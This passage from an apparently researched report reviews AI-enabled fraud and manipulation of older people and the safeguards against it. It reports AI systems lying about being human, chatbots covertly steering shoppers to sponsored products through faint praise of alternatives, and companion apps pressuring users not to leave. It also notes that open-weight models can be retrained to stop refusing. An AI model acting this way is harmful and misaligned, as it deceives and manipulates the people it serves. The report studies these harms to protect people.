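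One explanation is that image generators tend to produce average-looking faces, which feel familiar, and that older people rely more on familiarity. However, the task was hard because participants lay in a brain scanner and saw each face for three seconds before rating it, and the researchers had removed generated faces with obvious flaws. Someone looking at a dating profile has more time, but a criminal can also choose the most convincing picture. The images came from StyleGAN2, which is now several years old, so faces from newer generators may be harder to spot.

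In *Associative Memory and Trustworthiness of Artificial Faces in Young and Older Adults* (Alberts and Castel, 2025), two of the psychologists behind the UCLA email experiment asked 96 students and 96 people aged 54 to 81 to rate the trustworthiness of real and artificial faces from 0 to 10. The students trusted artificial faces less than real ones (3.83 against 4.97), while the older adults trusted both about equally (5.14 against 5.39). This suggests that older people may miss artificial features that younger people notice. However, the artificial faces came from older modelling software, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond to modern deepfakes.

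The researchers had not told participants that some faces were artificial. Alberts and Castel cite other work in which older and younger adults distrusted faces labelled as computer-generated to a similar degree. In their own experiment, both age groups lowered their ratings of faces after learning that the person had committed a scam. Older people evidently respond to information about someone's honesty, even if the face alone does not make them wary.

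Washburn and colleagues cite experiments in which training helped people tell generated faces from real ones, but say researchers still need to extend this work to older adults. Training that relies on visual flaws also goes out of date. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of studies that record where people look, found that synthetic images become harder to identify as they become more realistic and show fewer flaws.

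### Cloned voices

A cloned voice can frighten someone into believing that a relative is in danger. Deborah Del Mastro told a US Senate hearing in July 2026 about a fake kidnapping call that used her daughter's voice. "It was absolutely her voice," she said, according to *AI Scams Threaten Seniors* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. A terrified parent might mistake a stranger's voice for her child's even without AI, but experiments show that a cloned voice could plausibly have convinced Del Mastro.

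In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), 304 people heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, they judged the speakers to be the same about 80% of the time. They rarely confused two different people with similar voices, so they were not simply answering "same" every time. Another 300 people judged whether single recordings were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

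These were strangers' voices, but knowing the speaker may not make a clone easier to detect. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), participants correctly identified a clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test with grandparents and grandchildren.

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated a 2021 online game in which players hear a recording, say whether it is real and then get the answer. Players caught about as many fakes in the new version as in the old one (71.2% against 72.9%) but recognised fewer real voices (64.1% against 72.7%). The researchers conclude that people have become more sceptical of real speech, not worse at hearing the flaws in fakes.

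Signal detection theory suggests instead that players in the new study were worse at telling real voices from fake ones. These percentages give a sensitivity (d′) of 1.21 in 2021 and 0.92 in the new study, while response bias (c) moved only from about 0 to −0.10. Players caught the same share of fakes only because they rejected more real voices. The two versions used different recordings, which may account for some of the change. Players caught only 61.3% of fakes from commercial voice services, which were the hardest to detect.

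Practice seemed to help a little. Players were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds, while those who had played more than 15 rounds were right 71% of the time. Some of that difference may arise because people who were better at spotting fakes played for longer. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes another large experiment, in which hearing examples of fakes beforehand improved detection only slightly.

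Listening for signs of a human speaker can even mislead people. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 people on 16 short openings of scam calls, half in AI voices and half in human voices reading the same scripts. Participants were right only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They judged the voices by pauses, filler words and emotion, but the scripts gave the AI and human voices the same "uh"s and "um"s. The exact figure is unreliable because the study used only 22 listeners, two AI voices and two human readers, and people reading out written hesitations may sound unusually artificial. The experiment still shows why "listen for natural pauses" is bad advice.

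Older people are probably somewhat worse at detecting cloned voices, but the evidence is mixed. Barrington and colleagues found no effect of age, but their listeners were 35 on average. Müller and Choong found no trend either, but their age comparison stopped at 49. In the 2021 version of their game, older players did worse. Washburn and colleagues cite a study that found the same for voices, but say that results for deepfake videos are inconsistent. The age difference has little practical importance, because even young listeners make far too many mistakes to rely on their ears.

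Voice clones may still improve. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that clones did not sound more human than real voices, unlike generated faces, which can look more human than real ones.

Knowing whether a voice is AI would not tell a listener whether the call is a scam. Honest companies use AI voices for customer service, and criminals can pretend to be from a bank without cloning a voice. All 16 clips in the experiment by Bhatti and colleagues were scams, so a listener who correctly recognised a human voice would still have been hearing a scam.

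### Chat partners who take their time

A person who chats with someone over a longer period has more chances to notice that something is wrong, but also more reasons to overlook it. Gressel and colleagues tested this by asking 22 volunteers to chat with two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day each, for a week. The volunteers did not know that one partner was an AI. At the end of the week, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform in a real scam.

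The volunteers trusted the AI more than the human, and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people) to install its app, and the human persuaded 18% (about four). One volunteer called talking to the AI "almost addictive". Several had doubts, but an excuse usually reassured them. One asked the AI whether it was using AI to write its answers, and believed it when it said no.

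The experiment was small, and the two partners recommended different apps, which could explain part of the difference. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so the result doesn't show that AI does better than an experienced scammer. Most volunteers came from a university community, and the researchers report no results by age. But the AI models were much weaker than the ones available now.

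Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, which makes missed signs look obvious afterwards. Hindsight can't be the whole explanation, because people who had noticed no difference would have picked the right partner only about half the time. The conversations did contain signs, but the volunteers had not been looking for them. This result fits truth-default theory, described by Barnett and colleagues, according to which people believe what they see until they have a reason to doubt it. A warning at the start might therefore have helped, although people in real life aren't told that one of two partners is an AI.

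A single scam message has to contain the request, so the reader can judge everything at once. A romance scam may begin with weeks or months of ordinary conversation. The former scam workers said that junior staff handle this stage, then pass the victim to senior colleagues, who introduce the investment. Someone trained to look for requests and threats would find neither in the early messages and might reasonably conclude that the new friend is safe.

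When the request arrives, it seems to come from a friend. Scammers often let victims withdraw a small profit at first, so even a cautious person who tests the investment with a little money is reassured. Refusing also means giving up the relationship. Marti DeLiema, who has studied many fraud victims, told the online magazine Think Global Health that it is "nearly impossible" to get a victim to break off contact with the scammer.

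Some victims may not need to believe the persona is real. One told the magazine they knew the bot's love was not real, but added, "She texts me when I wake up." The victim's children called less than once a month. Better detection would not help this person, who already knew the bot's affection was fake.

### Checking instead of detecting

Many older people already protect themselves by checking. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 at an independent living facility in the north-eastern United States. They discussed scams in which a deepfake imitates a relative, often a grandchild, who urgently needs money. Some participants were frightened, and one said, "You really can't tell." Others doubted that a fake voice could fool them.

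Participants described several defences, mostly worked out with younger relatives. Some never answered unknown callers, reasoning that anyone with something important to say would leave a message. This keeps scammers away, but participants said they had also missed urgent medical calls. Others would ring the relative the caller claimed to be, which fails if the relative doesn't pick up. Many had agreed on a family password, or planned to ask a question that only a relative could answer. One caller who claimed to be a woman's grandson hung up when she asked which of her three grandsons he was.

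These checks don't depend on how good the fake is. A scammer with a perfect clone of a grandson's voice still can't answer the grandson's own phone or give a password that only the family knows. Calling a number the person already has will work as well as before, even as AI improves and fakes become harder to detect. Gressel and colleagues also suggest asking a suspicious chat partner to do something that people do better than AI, such as certain counting tasks, but this test stops working once models can do the task.

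Each routine has its own weakness. A password has to be remembered, and a stranger may find the answer to a family question on social media. Calling back works against someone impersonating a grandson or a bank, because the person can call the real one, but it doesn't work against an invented girlfriend, who has no independent number.

LaRubbio and colleagues also point out that people will ask for the password only if they find the call suspicious. If the voice is convincing, they may never think to ask. A better rule would depend on the request, so that people hang up and call back whenever anyone asks for money or a security code by phone, however genuine the caller sounds. People can follow this rule without suspecting anyone, and a real grandson is unlikely to mind if the family has agreed on it in advance. The Ugandan phone game taught a similar routine and still had an effect after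 six months, although it dealt with ordinary phone fraud. The focus groups show what older people are willing to try, but they did not measure whether a password or a call-back rule prevents losses.

In a survey by iProov, a company that sells identity checks, 39% of people aged 65 and over had never heard of deepfakes, so families would have to raise the subject first. A grandchild could explain deepfakes to a grandparent and agree on a password in the same conversation.

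### A persona without a criminal

Companies as well as criminals run synthetic personas. In August 2025 Reuters reported the case of a 76-year-old New Jersey man, cognitively impaired after a stroke, who set out to meet a chatbot persona created by Meta, Facebook's owner. In their chats on Facebook Messenger, the chatbot had told him that it was a real woman and had given him an address in New York. He fell on his way to the train and died of his injuries.

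A rule about requests for money would not have stopped him, because the chatbot did not ask for his savings. Meta's own product had lied about who was speaking, and its invitation to visit would have looked to him like a willingness to let him check.

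## Selling by chatbots and designs that maximise engagement

A chatbot instructed to promote certain products can steer most shoppers towards them while telling almost no lies, and few shoppers notice. In an experiment with 2,012 people, a warning and labels reduced this steering by only about 14%. Alerts during the conversation look more promising, but the evidence comes from one small study. Companion apps use cruder methods to keep people talking, and these work even on users who object to them.

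### Advertising and purchasing in today's assistants

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, people on the free plan or the low-cost Go plan may see ads. The ad appears below the chatbot's answer and is labelled. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT the basics*, lists the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, an image and a link as the parts of an ad. OpenAI chooses ads to suit the current conversation, and if several fit, it considers their relevance and each advertiser's bid. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats and whatever ChatGPT has stored about the user.

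OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers. The ads run on a separate system, and advertisers can't change what the chatbot writes. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. People can avoid ads by paying for a more expensive plan or by accepting fewer free messages a day. OpenAI also keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as personal health, so a woman of 70 who asks about hearing aids might not see any ads.

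Advertisers don't see people's conversations, but a user can message an advertiser through an ad, for example to ask questions before buying. The help page does not explain whether a person or a chatbot replies.

If OpenAI keeps its promise, an ad in ChatGPT is much like a labelled ad next to search results. But outsiders can't easily check whether it does, because such a system is hard to audit without access to its instructions and logs (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*). OpenAI could also change its policy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, once called advertising a "last resort".

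Other companies are taking similar steps. Salvi and colleagues list Google's ads in its AI search summaries and the shopping assistants built by Amazon (Rufus) and Walmart (Sparky). Retailers that run their own assistants have an interest in what users buy. OpenAI announced in 2025 that people could buy products inside ChatGPT. Salvi and colleagues also cite an estimate that about 23% of American consumers made a purchase with AI's help in December 2025.

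### Steering readers towards sponsored books

OpenAI has promised that its chatbot won't argue for an advertiser's product in its answers. Salvi and colleagues tested what could happen if a company allowed this. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, and the participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books on display to treat as sponsored, so these books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

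Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others told a chatbot what they liked to read, and it offered five books at a time, one of them sponsored. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

The chatbot had four versions. One put the sponsored book first but used the catalogue's own descriptions. A second was instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored book without admitting it. A third persuaded just as hard, but participants first read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside those products. The last was instructed to persuade so subtly that nobody would suspect it.

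| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot that hid its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

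The researchers measured detection accuracy by asking participants which books the system had favoured and counting how many of those were sponsored. Anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

A person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting the sponsored book first made little difference, whether on a search page or in a chat. The chatbot's arguments had a large effect, which was not limited to one company's model. The share of people who chose a sponsored book ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5, and even this gap could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons.

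Most people didn't notice any bias. Those who noticed it in the ordinary persuading version were right about which books it favoured 80% of the time. Even with the warning and on-screen labels, only 40% reported any bias. Some of the others may have thought that openly labelled promotion didn't count as bias, so this figure probably understates how many saw the labels.

The chatbot instructed to hide its intent had to tone down its pitch, which reduced the share of people choosing sponsored books by 20.5 percentage points, compared with 5.7 points for the warning and labels. Instructions meant to make the steering harder to detect therefore limited it more than telling people about it did.

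It is less clear that the steering harmed anyone. After choosing, participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it in each group, with no reliable differences. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real conviction. But it also means that nearly two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book, although books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. Most of them evidently didn't care much which book they got, and had little reason to resist a recommendation. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, a net 5% or so of the people who had talked to a persuading chatbot switched from the book to the dollar.

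Participants also enjoyed the experience, rating the persuading chatbot 4.16 out of 5 and the search page 3.85. A real company would promote whatever earned it the most, which might be more expensive or worse than the alternatives, and its customers might like the service just as much.

### Faint praise and small caveats

Salvi and colleagues checked each book description for 11 persuasion tactics, using AI models whose judgements they had compared with those of human coders. The ordinary persuading version of the chatbot almost always described the sponsored book with superlatives or emotional language that it didn't use for the other books. It often tied the book to the reader's stated tastes, and on average it wrote 67 more words about it. It rarely made provably false claims.

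The chatbot's descriptions of the other books best predicted whether readers chose the sponsored one. When the chatbot attached caveats to all the alternatives and none to the sponsored book, readers were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose the sponsored book than when it treated them alike (95% interval 11 to 31). When it gave the alternatives flat, minimal descriptions, the difference was 19 points (8 to 30). When it tied the sponsored book to the reader's tastes, the difference was 12 points. Appeals to a book's popularity had no clear link with what people chose, and superlatives were so common that the analysis could not show whether they mattered. These are correlations, because the chatbot picked its own tactics. It may have used more caveats with readers who were easy to persuade anyway.

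A list of classic sales tricks would not include the two strongest tactics. For example, the investment fraud lesson that Burke and colleagues tested taught tactics such as false expertise and artificial scarcity. Salespeople use these to strengthen the pitch for their own product, so a trained listener can notice them. Faint praise is hard to notice because it consists mostly of what the chatbot leaves out when it describes other products.

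One caveat in the researchers' codebook reads "Well-written, though some readers found the pacing slow". That could easily be true, and a plain one-line summary gives a reader nothing to object to. To notice a problem, the reader would have to compare all five descriptions and wonder why one book got a whole paragraph. In 16% of cases, even two researchers working from detailed definitions disagreed about whether a description was flat.

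Training could instead teach a habit, such as asking the chatbot to make the best case for each option it passed over, or looking those options up elsewhere before buying. Nobody in this experiment tried that, and participants had agreed not to search the web for information about the books.

### Why the warning did less than in politics

The warning about political chatbots that Orchinik and Rand tested seemed to work much better than this one. To compare the two, we first need to remove the sponsored choices that people would have made by chance, which is 20% in each group:

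Steering without a warning: 61.2 − 20 = 41.2 points

Steering with the warning and labels: 55.5 − 20 = 35.5 points

Reduction: (41.2 − 35.5) ÷ 41.2 = 5.7 ÷ 41.2 ≈ 14%

The 95% interval for the 5.7-point fall runs from a fall of 12.6 points to a rise of 1.1. The warning and labels may therefore have cut steering by as much as 31%, or not at all. Halving it would have required a fall of 20.6 points, which is very unlikely given these results.

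The shopping warning was clearly weaker than Orchinik and Rand's headline result, a cut of 48%, but their raw figures show a cut of only about a quarter. The same cut in the book experiment would be 10.3 points, which is inside the interval, so the two warnings may have been closer in strength than they look. The shopping comparison is also limited because the researchers did not randomly divide a single group into warned and unwarned shoppers. The warned shoppers took part in a second experiment about two weeks after the first. The researchers recruited both groups in the same way, which makes a large bias unlikely.

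If the gap is real, people's prior preferences probably explain part of it. Most adults already have a view on the death penalty, and a warning gives them a reason to stick to it. Someone who asks for a good mystery novel has no view about five titles they've never heard of, so the chatbot's recommendation may be their only reason to choose one over another.

The chatbot also controlled what the shoppers saw, since it offered the five books and wrote all the descriptions. Unlike someone discussing politics, a suspicious shopper therefore could check the chatbot's claims only against its own words.

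There was also usually no false claim to refute. A reader who knows that a book is sponsored can still think it sounds good. The sponsored books were selected at random, so choosing one wasn't a mistake. The chatbots occasionally presented the sponsorship label as a sign of quality.

Knowing that an assistant is steering them may not be enough to protect people. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Werner and others in which participants who had correctly realised this still often chose the product the assistant promoted.

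### Help during the conversation

People have to remember a warning given before a conversation while they are busy with something else. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, a tool that warns users at the moment the warning applies. A cartoon dog sits beside the chat window while a separate AI model checks each reply for manipulation. If the model detects any, the dog barks, names the suspected tactic and asks the user a question about the chatbot's reply, leaving the decision to the user.

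The researchers tested when help should come and how much effort it should require. They recruited 150 Americans, who each planned a week in Paris with a chatbot and then researched a presentation on social media. The chatbot was mostly helpful, but at ten fixed points it used one of five tactics: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in topics nobody had asked about, or encouraging something harmful. After each tactic, the participant had to make a choice, such as whether to accept the chatbot's suggestion.

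Each of the five groups had 30 people. Two groups read a briefing on the tactics beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message, which is close to active inoculation. Two other groups got the dog's alerts, and one of these could dismiss them while the other had to type a reply before continuing. Everyone could flag messages that seemed manipulative.

| Help | Followed the chatbot's steer | Flagged manipulative messages |
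|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alerts they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alerts that required a reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the alerts that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference to their choices. But the study doesn't show that alerts work better than prebunking. The two briefings lowered compliance by about 12 points, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.073), and with 30 people per group, the 6-point gap between the briefings and the dismissable alerts could easily be chance. Having to type a reply gave no detectable extra benefit. The researchers had expected it to help most, and suggest it may have distracted people from the message.

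One task closely resembled a shopping assistant steering a customer. The chatbot warmly recommended a Paris hotel that was more expensive and had lower Google ratings than the alternative, and participants could follow links to check. Half of the people without help chose it (15 of 30), compared with 13% of those with dismissable alerts (4 of 30). Unlike the sponsored books, this hotel was worse on both measures, so the alerts probably led to better choices, although participants weren't spending their own money.

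The other choices are harder to interpret. People accepted 77% of the suggestions that came with flattery, but a restaurant recommended with flattery may still be good. The alerts were also unreliable. Judged against the researchers' script, the dog barked at about 4 of the 18 ordinary replies and missed about 1 of the 10 manipulative ones, so nearly a third of its alerts were false. The researchers report only the choices that followed manipulation, not those that followed ordinary replies, so we can't tell whether the alerts helped people recognise manipulation or made them resist every suggestion.

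Of the 150 participants, 120 flagged no manipulative messages. Those who got dismissable alerts were no more aware of manipulation afterwards than those without help, but their choices still changed. If the trial had measured only recognition, the alerts would have appeared to fail.

Like an on-screen notice, the alerts don't rely on the user's memory. But someone would have to install the tool, and it would read every conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose an openly available model partly so that a later version could run on the user's own device.

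### When users say goodbye

Companion apps offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and most earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. An AI model played the user and said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers classified the app's reply. They did this 200 times for each app.

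In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure. The share ranged from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer, or hinted at something interesting to come. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation. It used none of these tactics in 200 goodbyes, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

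The audit can't show that the companies planned these replies. In three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and on Character.ai, for example, users create the characters. A character may try to keep a user from leaving because its creator wrote it that way or because the company trained the model on what keeps people talking, but the user gets the same message in both cases.

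De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a goodbye. Jessie answered in one of six ways, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Further messages | Further time |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
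| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

All five tactics kept people longer than the polite goodbye did, but the claim that they increase engagement by up to 14 times is true only of the number of messages. The most effective tactic, the promise of one more thing, kept people for an extra 82 seconds. That is little time in one conversation, though an app can repeat the tactic every day. Its reach is limited because many people leave without saying goodbye. The researchers examined three sets of real conversations and found a goodbye in 12% to 23% of them. Longer conversations were more likely to include one, so the heaviest users would get these replies most often.

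The promise of one more thing kept people talking by making them curious, while the other tactics tended to make them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. One participant answered a pleading chatbot with "You take care of yourself too".

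It is much easier to teach people to spot this kind of pressure than faint praise, because it fits in a single message and has recognisable wording. But many of these participants already knew they wanted to leave, and some told Jessie it was being creepy, yet they still replied. A simple rule, such as saying goodbye once and then closing the app, would probably help more than practice in recognising the tactics.

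Guilt had no detectable effect in the experiment. The researchers had thought a null result likely, because people usually feel guilty towards someone they are close to, and these participants had chatted with Jessie for only 15 minutes. A widower who has talked to the same companion every evening for a year might find "Please don't leave" much harder to ignore. But the tactics may also drive customers away. In a later experiment, the same replies made people more inclined to quit the app and to criticise it to others, especially when the replies were needy or coercive.

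### Few older participants

None of these experiments reports results by age. In the book experiment, 129 of the 2,012 participants were 65 or over, or about 26 in each group, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. The AI Watchdog participants were aged 18 to 81 but averaged 41, and those who said goodbye to Jessie averaged 42. Three-quarters of the book buyers used AI assistants at least a few times a week, so they were more familiar with chatbots than many older people are.

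Older people's skill at judging headlines may not protect them from manipulative chatbots. In the AI Watchdog study, people who did better on a test of spotting misinformation flagged slightly more of the chatbot's manipulative messages, but they followed its suggestions just as often. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the suggestions, although the researchers measured trust only after the conversations.

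Experience may help people resist a chatbot's persuasion when they buy familiar products. Someone who has bought the same brand of coffee for 40 years has a firm preference that a chatbot would have to overcome. But many of the expensive things people buy late in life, such as a hearing aid or a stairlift, are first purchases from brands they don't know. These buyers are in a similar position to the readers choosing among five unfamiliar novels, but a bad choice would cost them far more.

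## Safeguards in models, platforms, phones and payments

Structural safeguards can stop a fraud the victim has not recognised, but the evidence for most of them is weaker than the evidence for training. Companies and governments publish how many scams they blocked, but seldom how many honest calls or payments they blocked by mistake. Meta's internal tests produced some of the more informative results, with checks on advertisers' identities cutting scam ads by up to 29%. Lawful selling needs different safeguards, because the company that wants to persuade the customer also controls the model.

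### Refusals by AI models

A fraud may start with a request to a chatbot. AI companies can train their models to refuse to write scams, and can monitor for misuse and close the accounts responsible. But Reuters and Heiding still obtained persuasive phishing emails from AI for their test. Much of what scammers ask for also looks innocent, such as a translation of "Did you sleep well?", and refusing such requests would block legitimate users too. Monitoring a whole account is more promising, because someone who sends the same affectionate message to forty strangers stands out.

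These controls work only on models that a company runs itself. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run it, and the developer can't recall the copies. No provider then sees the conversations or can close an account, and a skilled user can retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

Honest users also value independence from outside companies. Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, built a scam detector on open-weight models so that people could keep their conversations private, but these models give criminals the same privacy.

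Criminals don't need the best model. The models in the week-long WhatsApp experiment were much weaker than today's, yet they did better than the human partners. Refusals by leading models probably make fraud less convenient, but counts of refused requests or closed accounts don't measure how much fraud these measures prevent, because a criminal may switch to another model.

### Advertisements and fake accounts

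Many victims first meet a scammer through an advertisement or a friend request. Meta (2026) says that in 2025 it removed 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres and more than 159 million scam ads, 92% of the ads before anyone reported them. These figures don't show how many scam ads and accounts Meta missed.

Internal documents obtained by Reuters show that Meta estimated in late 2024 that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). The 15 billion figure includes every time an ad appeared on someone's screen, so it isn't comparable with the number of ads removed. Meta also projected that scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue. It later called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", and a representative quoted by The Media Leader said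 that real scams might have accounted for 3% to 4%.

The documents also show that Meta banned advertisers only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged other likely scammers more for their ads. If 100 advertisers each had a 90% chance of being fraudulent, this policy would save about 10 honest firms from a wrongful ban and let about 90 fraudsters keep advertising. Meta says that scam reports fell in tests of the higher prices. But because Meta chooses ads to match users' interests, people who clicked on a scam ad were likely to see more of them, so this leniency harmed them most.

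Identity checks make it harder for a banned scammer to return under a new name. In Meta's tests, scam ads immediately fell by as much as 29% in places that required checks on all advertisers, such as Taiwan, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025). Taiwan's digital ministry reports that investment scam ads fell by 96% and ads that impersonate someone fell by 94%. But these figures cover only two kinds of scam, and Taiwan had also introduced AI scanning of ads, a public reporting site and heavy fines. Meta's figure is a better guide to the effect of identity checks alone.

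Even 29% overstates the worldwide benefit, because when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often in other countries. Meta's staff concluded that national rules would partly move the harm elsewhere unless every country enforced them. They estimated that checking all advertisers would cost about $2 billion, and that Meta could lose up to 4.8% of its revenue. Meta now plans for verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%.

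In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta worked to reduce scams and other banned content from Chinese advertisers. Over that period, such ads fell from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese ad revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, which it says was always temporary, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. The rebound makes it more likely that the team's work caused the fall.

Outsiders have trouble measuring any of this. In Japan, Meta staff worked out which search terms people used to find scam ads in its public ad library, then ran the same searches and deleted what they found. The company says this removed the ads from its platforms as well. The deletions also made the library look cleaner to regulators than the platforms were. In December 2026, the European Commission announced preliminary findings that there were millions of deceptive ads on Facebook and Instagram, according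 to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Meta rejects the findings.

### Blocking phone numbers

Phone companies can block a scammer's number, but they have to be quick because scammers rarely use the same one for long. In South Korea, suspending a number used for voice phishing, in which callers impersonate officials, banks or relatives, used to take two or three days. Since November 2025, police and phone companies have done it within ten minutes, according to Money Today's *Voice phishing incidents decline for 10th consecutive month…Losses down by 43%* (2026). By September 2026, they had suspended 115,088 numbers for seven days each. The government did not report how many belonged to innocent people.

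The Korea Times' *Voice phishing crimes drop 40% thanks to tougher measures* (2026) reports that between October 2025 and July 2026, voice phishing cases fell 39.9% from a year earlier, to 12,554, and losses fell 43.2%, to 632.4 billion won ($462.5 million). It also gives the figures for October alone, so readers can calculate the averages for the other months.

| | October | Monthly average, November to July |
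|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 1,824 | 2,120 |
| 2025–26 | 1,226 | 1,259 |

Cases fell by a third in October, before rapid blocking began and before the government's AI call alerts arrived in December. Over the next nine months, cases averaged slightly more than in October. The new technology therefore can't explain the initial fall, though it may have prevented a rise like the one a year earlier. In Financial News' *Police Report Decline in Phishing Crimes Starting October* (2025), police attributed the fall to launching a joint response team in September and bringing a group of suspects back from Cambodia in early October.

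Slower scams have proved harder to reduce. Korean losses to newer types, including investment chatrooms and romance scams, fell by only 11.7% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, to 293.8 billion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Take Action*. That is nearly half the amount lost to voice phishing in ten months.

Another approach is to make legitimate calls easier to recognise. In the United States, the STIR/SHAKEN system checks whether a call comes from the number on the screen, but a scammer can also have a genuine number. Singapore's major banks now confirm their own calls through their apps, and police plan to test a single number prefix for government calls, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). Such measures could help older people who miss calls about their health because they ignore every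 unknown caller.

### Alerts during a call

If a scam call gets through, software on the phone can check it for signs of fraud. Samsung's phone app analyses calls from unknown numbers and shows one of two levels of warning, as The Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Surging Over Lunar New Year, Detected in Real Time* explains. The analysis happens on the phone, which protects privacy. The feature comes with recent Samsung phones, so their owners don't have to find and install it, but older phones don't have it. The Korean phone company KT offers a similar service to any Android user who installs two apps.

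KT reports that its alerts were 90.3% accurate in their first two months. Of 1,528 calls they flagged, KT confirmed that 392 came from numbers on a police blacklist or from people impersonating police or prosecutors. The company claims the alerts prevented about 16 billion won in losses, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KT AI Voice Phishing Detection Service Prevents 16 Billion KRW in Damage*. It multiplied the 392 calls by the average loss in a voice phishing case, about 41 million won. But that average covers only successful frauds, and most scam calls fail even without an alert.

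KT admits to some false alarms, mostly on calls about bills and debts. Commsrisk, a website about risks in the phone industry, criticises KT for being vague about how many. The service analysed about 14.6 million calls in the first half of 2025, according to Financial News, so wrongly flagging just 1% of them would mean 146,000 false alarms. Customers who get many false alarms will learn to ignore the correct ones too.

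Sharevski, Evans and colleagues (2024) tested spoken warnings in *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*. They phoned 36 blind and 36 sighted people with an imitation scam that asked them to press a key. Some heard a warning first. The title overstates the result, because nobody in the group without a warning pressed the key. The only two people who pressed it had heard a warning. One had trouble with a screen reader, and the other wanted to waste the scammer's time.

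If someone opens a participating banking app while sharing their screen on a call with an unknown number, Android shows a warning and makes them wait 30 seconds before continuing. Google claims in *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* that this has helped thousands of British users end such calls, but it gives no comparison with people who didn't see the warning and doesn't report how many users carried on despite it.

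Android's warning appears only if the caller is not in the user's contacts, and Google's separate tool for detecting scam conversations also ignores contacts, according to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*. Excluding contacts avoids false alarms and protects private calls, but it leaves a gap that matters most in romance and investment fraud, where the victim has probably saved the scammer's number by the time the scammer asks for money.

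### Warnings, delays and holds on payments

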